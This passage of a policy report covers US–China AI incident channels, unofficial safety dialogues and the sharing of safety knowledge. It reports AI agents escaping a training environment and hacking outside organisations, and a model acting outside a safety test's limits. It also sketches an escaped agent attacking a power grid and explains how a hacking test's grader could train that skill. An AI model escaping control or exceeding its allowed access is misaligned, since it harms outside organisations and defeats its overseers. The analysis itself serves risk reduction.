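- **Trust should come first.** Beijing has often wanted agreement on political principles before technical arrangements, and regards a hotline without them as a sign that the two countries are enemies.
- **Officers lack the authority to answer.** In a crisis, senior party leaders decide what to say. A general who picks up the phone before they have decided takes a personal risk.

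China also suspends military talks to show displeasure, which gives it a reason to keep them easy to suspend. The Soviet government protested too, but it kept the hotline and the naval reviews out of most disputes. Soviet leaders had also come close to nuclear war with the United States in 1962, an experience Chinese leaders have not shared.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system would not require strategic trust, only that China and the United States accept that both are vulnerable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, although the Chinese statement gave few details.

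### The AI incident channel

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

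Both governments announced an agreement after the Washington summit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two English texts, which differ in small ways:

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
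| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's first report, refers to "AI-related incidents", which could cover even more. The White House applies "super intelligence" (SI) to all AI, but the term usually means AI far beyond human ability. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could therefore argue that it was not an SI incident.

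Neither text defines an incident. Bessent's September proposal concerned harm to national security. By November he described alerts about serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The two descriptions cover different events. A laboratory might lose control of a model for an hour without harming anyone abroad, and a terrorist group might cause enormous harm with a model that neither government can identify.

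In an interview a week after the summit, Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He also said he planned to propose a notification process. The leaders had apparently agreed on the principle and left the procedure for later.

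It is also unclear who would answer an alert. Economic officials led the negotiations on both sides, but neither the US Treasury nor He's office runs a cyber defence centre. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. As of early December, there was still no public sign that the agreed channel had opened or been used.

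Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel should count as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country can develop. Trump could therefore agree to it in September even though he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

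The channel would need very little technology. Paper tape and teleprinters protected messages well enough in 1963, and good encryption software is now free. The alerts themselves could be more sensitive, because a detailed one might reveal a weakness in a power grid or how American analysts detect intruders, but the sender can leave most of this out. American export rules on hacking tools also exempt know-how shared to respond to a cyber incident.

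### An attack on a power grid

American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have warned that a cyber operation by an AI system could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

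AI agents have already broken into computers without anyone ordering an attack. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI models escaped from a training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that Anthropic found its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also acted outside the limits of a safety test.

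Suppose that an AI agent gets into the control systems of several American power companies one night and starts switching off substations. A notification would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. **The companies recognise an attack.** Operators see switches opening without an order, cut off remote access and call the government. They may lose time by treating it as an equipment fault, or by asking their lawyers first.
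2. **Analysts look for the source.** They find that the agent uses a Chinese model and runs on rented servers in Brazil. Anyone can download the model, so this says little about who started the agent, or whether anyone meant it to attack. Under pressure, officials may treat the model's nationality as the attacker's.
3. **Washington decides whether to send an alert.** If the channel covers only incidents with a country's own models, American officials have nothing to report, and Chinese officials may not know that anything has happened. The 1971 agreement avoided this gap for missiles by covering unidentified objects.
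4. **The message reaches someone who can act.** It might go to the wrong ministry or wait for a senior official to wake up. In January 1995 Norway had told Russia about a research rocket weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. The crew reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on.
5. **Beijing investigates.** Officials ask the developer and Chinese cloud companies for records. The developer has none for a copy that somebody downloaded. If the agent did escape from a Chinese laboratory, its managers may hide that from their own government. Lim and Kok point out that the plans give private companies no role, although companies would hold most of the evidence.
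6. **Beijing replies, and Washington decides whether to believe it.**

All this would probably take longer than the attack. In December 2015, hackers struck three Ukrainian power companies within about half an hour and cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers. An alert would seldom prevent an outage, but it could still help prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

Whether it does depends on what the reply contains. Suppose American officials initially see a 30% chance that China attacked deliberately, a 30% chance that an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and a 40% chance that someone else was responsible. Beijing can either issue a bare denial or send useful evidence, such as server records and an offer to shut down accounts. The officials guess that it would send evidence 5% of the time if it had ordered the attack, 50% if an agent had escaped and 30% if someone else were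 responsible.

| Explanation | Before the reply | After a bare denial | After useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate Chinese attack | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Escape from a Chinese laboratory | 30% | 21% | 53% |
| Someone else | 40% | 39% | 42% |

A bare denial of a deliberate attack makes the Americans more suspicious, because a guilty government would almost certainly send one. To be useful, evidence must nearly rule out such an attack. A skilled attacker could forge records, so the Americans would need details they could check for themselves. A hotline could still make things worse if the two sides haven't agreed on a list of questions.

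An unanswered call would be dangerous too, because American officials might take it as a sign of guilt when, given the record since 1999, it might mean only that nobody in Beijing had permission to speak. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a duty officer will confirm receipt within, say, 15 minutes without commenting on the cause of the incident. They could then test the agreement by sending a mock alert at an inconvenient hour and timing the answer.

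## Unofficial US–China talks on AI safety

Experts outside government were discussing AI accidents years before Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. Between the official AI talks of May 2024 and the Beijing summit of May 2026, American and Chinese specialists discussed these risks mainly in unofficial meetings. Like the Pugwash conferences, these meetings depend on private money and on the same people returning each time.

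### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, took over the American team in about 2023. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, has taken part from the start.

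The teams published nothing for the first few years. Participants later described their methods in a public discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Before early meetings, each team wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, considered these memos among the most useful exchanges. A military that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers will expect that rival to rush out unsafe systems and will be tempted to rush too. Evidence that the rival does understand them weakens that temptation.

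The teams later played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents without saying which country had caused them. At in-person meetings, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. This let participants discuss nuclear escalation without defending their own governments. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, which let each see what the other feared most.

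The main published result is a glossary of military AI terms, which appeared in August 2024. It gives the definitions published by the two governments' agencies side by side, starting with terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", without trying to reconcile them into a single definition for each term. Interpreters and negotiators who attended none of the meetings can use it, so it passes the second test of coexistence, a usable product. There is no public evidence that either government has changed its conduct because of it.

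More than 40 participants met in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026 for the fourteenth round. They discussed what "loss of control" means and the misuse of AI by non-state groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks began with weapons and now also cover the dangers of civilian models.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started a second series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now organises the meetings with local partners. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for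 U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, lists Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, among the main funders of unofficial AI talks in general.

Each meeting has ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a certain capability; independent audits; rapid shutdown of systems that cross red lines; a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
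| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines: copying or improving itself without approval, seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving its makers or regulators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Joint emergency plans; proof of safety before the release of very capable models; funds for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Human control of advanced AI; safety evaluations before release; red lines that others can check; research on systems that are safe by design |
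| London, April 2026 | Protection of power grids and hospitals from AI cyberattacks; testing before release; exchange of information on threats; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The early statements made ambitious proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposed letting a country's developers into global markets only if an international audit found the country's rules strict enough. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice, called for developers to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other experts that a system is safe. Nobody knows how to write one for a frontier model that provides the confidence engineers expect for a bridge. The Venice statement also called on governments to separate safety from their competition over AI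 capabilities, which is close to what Americans who support both talks and chip controls now propose.

In London the scientists concentrated on criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. A month later, Bessent named the same danger as a subject for official talks. The scientists may have helped to put it on the agenda, but Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced only ten days before they met, had alarmed both governments anyway.

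One London request asks governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities and to delay the release of models that reach them (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The text calls this particularly important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies release most of their leading models with open weights. Yao and Zhang therefore signed a request that would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, which makes their signatures hard to dismiss as a repetition of official policy.

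### Other channels

Several other groups discuss AI as part of a wider agenda or have started more recently:

- **Digital economy.** The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published recommendations from the eighth round of a Track II dialogue held in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry discussed AI and semiconductors at the same table.
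- **Track 1.5.** Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, met in Beijing in August 2026 for the third round of a dialogue established in 2023. AI was one of several subjects, alongside trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).
- **Loss of control.** A delegation from an American think tank visited Shanghai and Beijing for six days in April 2026 to discuss AI that escapes human control, as Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts.
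- **Europe.** The Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). These give Chinese experts a Western audience that does not depend on relations with Washington.

### Go-betweens and joint reports

Much of the contact depends on a few organisations that understand both countries. The best known is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with a research centre on AI governance at Oxford. Concordia has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and ran the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. It also publishes an English newsletter on Chinese debates. Around the May 2026 summit, Concordia summarised Chinese experts'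 writing on AI talks and warned that their views were not official policy. Without such guidance, an American official who reads no Chinese would have trouble telling a scholar's proposal from a government position.

China has also created a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a loose coalition that includes Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two research bodies with direct government ties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. Its obvious American partner, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, under an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than in its dangers.

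Chinese scientists also help write international assessments. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries, including China, signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Tse, Yao and Zhang sat on the steering committee for its successor, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Yao and Zhang also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a Bengio-led review of the science.

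These reports give the two countries a shared starting point. Xiao proposed in September 2026 that the official dialogue organise its work around the safety report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Delegates could then debate each danger without first negotiating a list. Whether they have adopted the proposal is not public.

### Where the nuclear statement came from

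*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says that unofficial statements on AI informed later official negotiations. The best test of this claim is the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before.

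| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua talks begin in private |
| March 2021 | A US government commission on AI recommends seeking such a pledge from China and Russia |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon's nuclear policy review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official AI talks |
| February 2024 | Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment publicly suggests the pledge |
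| April 2024 | Brookings reports that the two unofficial teams agree on the principle |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm it |

On the public record, an American government commission proposed the pledge before any participant in the unofficial talks did. The teams may have discussed it privately before 2021, but they have not published minutes. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that by November 2023 the White House wanted to raise the subject with China. Sheehan's suggestion, quoted in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), came three months later.

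Kahl said only that the unofficial talks had revealed agreement on the principle, which the presidents later endorsed. Andrew Forrest, the mining billionaire who founded Minderoo, went further and traced the progress to the glossary. The dates do not fit Forrest's account well. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials had started by late 2023. The two teams did not discuss the glossary's first six terms until February 2024, and it came out that August.

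Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls Track II discussions valuable but does not credit them with the statement. He describes two obstacles that officials faced. Chinese leaders distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to differ openly with Moscow to agree. Professors could do little about the second obstacle. As a former official, Sullivan also has some reason to emphasise what officials achieved.

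Ideas could also have passed from the government to the talks. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published its 2022 review, and he joined the unofficial dialogue after leaving the job. By then, the American team was explaining a position Washington had already adopted.

The talks had more scope to influence the Chinese side, because Beijing had not yet taken a public position. They could have shown Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap and Americans that it was worth pursuing. This is plausible, and Soviet scientists may have played a somewhat similar role in missile defence, but confirming it would require knowing what the Chinese participants told their government, and when. MacCarthy and Schonander's argument that both governments already favoured human control is compatible with Sullivan's long negotiation, because a government can hold a policy for years before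 it agrees to announce it alongside a rival.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. A president who acted on a faulty AI warning of incoming missiles would still meet its requirement of human control. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests breaking the systems into steps to find the risks in each, and extending the principle to other strategic weapons. Unofficial talks could begin by identifying which other weapons it should cover.

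### Whether research cooperation grew

China Focus argues that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" under the second Trump administration while policy cooperation collapsed. Its sensible explanation is that private foundations can keep paying for AI talks whoever is in office, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank when they lost interest.

The available meeting counts are better evidence that the talks have survived than that they have grown. The first nine Brookings–Tsinghua rounds were about six and a half months apart on average, and the next five were about five months apart. That is a small increase in frequency, and the pandemic may explain the slower start. The International Dialogues met twice in 2024 but only once in 2025 and once in 2026.

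The number of joint US–China papers also held steady. Wired counted the papers at the NeurIPS conference that had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. There were 134 out of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. The count covers all of AI, and the trend for safety papers may have been different. Papers also usually appear months after the work behind them, so the 2025 figure partly reflects earlier contacts.

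Xiao describes a growing number of Track II dialogues but fewer opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly. The dialogues may be replacing some of the ordinary contact that researchers used to have through visits and conferences. However, a meeting of 40 invited experts cannot give hundreds of younger researchers a chance to work together.

### Who attends and whom they reach

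The same people appear repeatedly in these talks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of signatories published by the research group FAR AI, shows that Yao signed the first three statements. Yao and Zhang are also on the Singapore committee and among the safety report's advisers, so the number of channels overstates how many people take part. Repeated contact does have a purpose, since Meserole says that dinners and private conversations built the trust that later kept the talks going through the pandemic. Xiao adds that more than 20 Chinese experts contribute to the Brookings dialogue, even if they do not attend every round.

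A more serious problem is that the Americans who attend these dialogues have little to do with those who brief Congress on AI strategy, according to China Focus. If so, adding a few supporters of tighter chip controls to the American delegations would probably increase their influence more than adding safety scientists would.

Critics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely or reach decision-makers. As with the Soviet scientists, closeness to the state gives participants more access but less independence. There are signs of both effects. A former vice foreign minister headed the Tsinghua centre when the talks began. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned at that summer's Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could escape control, and Geoffrey Hinton privately discussed safety with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special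 Edition*.

Chinese participants disagree with each other on some subjects. At the Brookings event, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as people, while Xiao said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed they would. There was less to discuss on military policy. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published its rules for military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

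Company staff are often missing from these talks, although they know the most about frontier models. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories to the first International Dialogues statement. Four worked at Chinese institutions, and none listed a leading AI developer as an employer. Academics can speak more freely than employees, but they cannot promise that a company will add a test or delay a release. The talks have some links to industry. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading American developers, and the digital economy dialogue invites business people.

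Finally, the statements are not binding. Edelman, a veteran of the Brookings dialogue, regards this as an advantage because governments can consider an idea while denying any connection with it. He also told Brookings that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. This is a good argument for using unofficial talks to prepare proposals. But the talks do nothing to get a proposal adopted, and in China adoption depends heavily on the top leadership. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan stressed the need for a "green light from the top" in Beijing.

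### How chip controls affect the talks

Xiao said in 2025 that each new round of sanctions made the Brookings dialogue harder, although it continued. In 2026 she asked both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a meeting. She also said researchers feared that attending could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Nobody has published a list of people who declined invitations, so the effect of these fears on attendance is unknown.

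Some of the Chinese organisations most involved in safety are on the Entity List. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to host the 2024 International Dialogue in Beijing, and its chairman had signed the first statement. BIS listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the academy in March. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an open model from Z.ai helped to contain them, according to Xiao.

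Americans can still discuss published work with the academy's scientists, but an AI company's lawyers may decide that a meeting is not worth the risk of staff discussing unpublished work. The controls therefore probably discourage company staff more than professors, worsening the existing imbalance.

Technology controls also make some subjects easier to work on than others. Participants need no licence to compile a glossary of published definitions or run a war game about a fictional accident. The visiting-researcher programmes that the scientists in Beijing proposed in 2024 would run into visa restrictions and could involve controlled know-how. The London statement calls for the leading AI countries to develop their own ability to test models for dangerous skills, which they can do without sharing any models.

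Conversation has stopped on access to the models themselves. Anthropic invited organisations in 15 countries, but none in China, to use Claude Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. They accept that access could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but consider the subject too politically sensitive even for the agenda of the official talks.

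## Which AI safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening a rival

Knowledge about how to make AI safe can often also help a rival build better AI. Chinese engineers who learn a better way to make a model obey its users can build a better model, whereas hearing that American warheads had coded locks could not help Soviet engineers build a better bomb. AI models can have a similar double use. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic would not let a Chinese think tank use, can help a defender repair software or help an attacker break into it.

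### Where safety and capability overlap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a safety method that can also strengthen a rival. It trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches them to follow instructions in general. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The computation needed to generate each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the smaller model needed less than 1% as much. It did not know more than GPT-3, but it was much better at doing what people asked. A method with that effect partly makes up for a country's shortage of chips.

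Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, a side effect researchers call a capability externality. The Singapore AI Safety Institute compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information, and says that certain safety advances likewise give little competitive edge. The comparison fits a warning about a faulty part, which doesn't make anyone's aircraft faster, but it fits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) poorly because RLHF also makes models more useful.

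Tests for dangerous abilities overlap with capability in a different way. RAND notes that a test of hacking skill could also help train that skill into a model. A developer might do it like this:

1. Run the model 100 times on each of the test's 200 tasks, which gives 20,000 attempts.
2. Let the test's automatic grader check them all. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the grader finds about 1,000 successes.
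3. Train the model on those successes, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Without the grader, experts would have to check 20,000 attempts by hand. So the tasks and the grader are the parts of the test most useful to someone who wants a dangerous model, but another laboratory also needs both to repeat the test.

Testers also try to get a model's best performance, because a test that underestimates a danger is worse than no test. The techniques they use can be valuable in themselves. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised a model's score on a set of school maths problems from 10% to 41% by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have this kind of instruction built in.

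Some safety methods should help a rival less than others. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggests three in its 2024 guide to unofficial dialogues, *Topics for Track IIs*: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping a system from seeking excessive influence, and detecting when one is behaving dangerously. Even these have some commercial value, because a company that can quickly spot a misbehaving agent can safely leave its agents unsupervised for longer.

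In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the two governments to decide subject by subject what to share. They reject the simpler rule of competing on capability and sharing everything about safety.

### Safety research needs chips too

The amount of compute that safety research needs depends on the kind of research. The model with 100 billion parameters in the earlier example performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A thorough test with 1,000 tasks, 100 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt would need about 10²¹ operations. A single chip would take 29 days to do this at the speed assumed earlier.

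An experiment on training takes much more computation. To learn whether a new training method makes the model safer, a researcher might have to repeat 1% of the original training run. That takes 60 times as many operations as the test, or 100 chips for about 17 days, and most studies need many such runs with different settings. Chip controls therefore do little to stop Chinese scientists from testing finished models, but they can seriously slow research into why training produces safe or unsafe ones.

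*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), a news analysis, puts China's computing power at one-seventh of America's. If laboratories in both countries devoted the same share of their computing power to safety, Chinese safety researchers would have one-seventh as much as American ones. Chinese laboratories may well devote a smaller share, since a company short of chips also needs them to serve paying customers.

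An international research cluster, one idea that Bucknall and colleagues consider, would ease this shortage. A cluster of 758 H100s in a neutral country would be near the threshold in the November 2026 rule and could complete 20 of these training experiments in about 46 days. But its operators would have to make sure visiting researchers used it for safety work, because the same chips could train a commercial or military model.

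### Four risks and four areas of research

The most systematic attempt to sort the subjects is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Bengio and two RAND researchers, asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together. They named four risks:

- The work makes the most advanced AI everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
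- It helps the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It reveals secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then graded four areas of research against each risk: verification (checking claims about AI systems), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software tools), and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

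| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Reveals other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

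Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Their main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Verification is also fairly safe because confirming a known fact about a model seldom improves the model, though inspectors may see more of a data centre than they need to. Infrastructure is the riskiest to share because people can use shared computers for almost anything.

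Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise against the other two. Their grades are judgements based on examples rather than measurements, and cover only the risks. The table therefore helps to estimate c in the inequality at the start, but not Δp or H, and the safest subject to share could easily be one that prevents no accidents.

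None of the paper's four areas covers methods for training a model to behave well, although the paper gives RLHF, one such method, as an example of a capability externality. The table therefore omits the work that overlaps most with capability, and its mild grades (none worse than "moderate") do not apply to AI safety as a whole.

### Technical and non-technical cooperation

RAND suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects and discuss how organisations manage risk. Its examples include incident reporting, red lines, lessons from running a safety institute and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to adopt a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain ability.

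The line between technical and non-technical help is easy for an official to apply, but it is too crude for verification. A method for checking a training log is highly technical, yet it would do little to strengthen a rival. RAND accepts that non-technical help could also encourage riskier use of AI. American officials had a similar fear about helping Pakistan put better locks on its nuclear weapons.

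In response to the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a powerful training method secret, but a weak one for withholding a method that only prevents accidents, because the delay would just leave Chinese systems less safe for longer.

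### What the two sides could discuss

Two other studies looked for subjects the governments might discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues drew 430 passages from their 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They found strong or moderate overlap on the reliability of AI systems and the need for transparent algorithms, among other subjects. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, says the researchers excluded topics they considered too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. Because their method compares only official language, it can't show whether a detailed discussion would reveal sensitive information.

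Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 people for an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six came from unofficial AI safety dialogues. They gave each of twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely official talks were to make real progress and one for how much the topic mattered in reducing serious risks.

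Both groups thought most of the topics valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about feasibility. They rated only two topics above 50%: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state groups, controls on models' biological knowledge, and the danger of models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

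The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a borderline topic past the cutoff. The gap between the groups is more credible because it appeared on nearly every topic. The former officials' doubts about feasibility deserve more weight because they have watched many talks fail, but the safety specialists are probably better judges of which technical dangers matter.

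| Study | Question | Evidence | Best prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and colleagues | What are the risks of joint research? | Judgement of 22 researchers | Protocols, verification |
| RAND | What would help China's AI least? | Argument from examples | Risk management, incident reporting |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Where do concerns overlap? | 430 passages from 44 documents | Reliability, transparency |
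| Kimmel | What is feasible and valuable? | Ratings by 13 experts | Weapons misuse, non-state groups, nuclear risk |

The sharpest disagreement is over biological weapons. Kimmel's panel ranked them near the top of the topics for cooperation, while Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint tests in this field could reveal sensitive knowledge. Both can be right, because two governments can discuss how to keep terrorists from misusing models without exchanging tests. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification fairly safe, but Kimmel thinks that China, while it is still behind, is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires.

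These studies are less independent than they look, because Siddiqui jointly led two of them and Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from one of those two. None of the researchers asked Chinese officials what they would be willing to discuss. However, a commentary from Tsinghua CISS in Beijing offers some support, as it also describes misuse by non-state groups as perhaps the most promising place to start.

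The former officials' second choice, repairing software, may not need much cooperation. Sharing a list of unrepaired flaws would show each side what to attack. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix open-source software on a large scale. Chinese users could then download the repaired versions like everyone else.

### A shared form for reporting incidents

A format for reporting incidents is a protocol, so it ought to be among the safest things to share. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and breaks into another company's server. A report in the shared format might give the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, how serious the harm was, whether the agent is still running and whom to call. It would leave out the model's design and the flaw the agent exploited.

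A form like this does almost nothing to advance AI, because it describes a failure and contains no method for building anything. A question about how the laboratory stopped the agent could help the rival a little, since the answer might describe a good monitoring system. The laboratory could answer "automatic shutdown" without giving details.

Secrets are more likely to leak through many reports than through one, because a rival could use the number of reports to estimate the scale of a laboratory's work. If both countries know that agents escape about once in a million hours of use, a rival that receives five escape reports in a month could estimate that the laboratory ran its agents for about five million hours. The two governments could reduce this risk by reporting only serious incidents and describing the harm in broad bands instead of exact figures.

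A dishonest government could also misuse the form by sending false alarms to waste the other side's time, or by attacking a system that a report had shown to be vulnerable. Waiting to describe the flaw until engineers have fixed it would deal with the risk of attack but make the first report less useful. A sensible arrangement would be to send a short alert straight away and a fuller account of the causes some weeks later.

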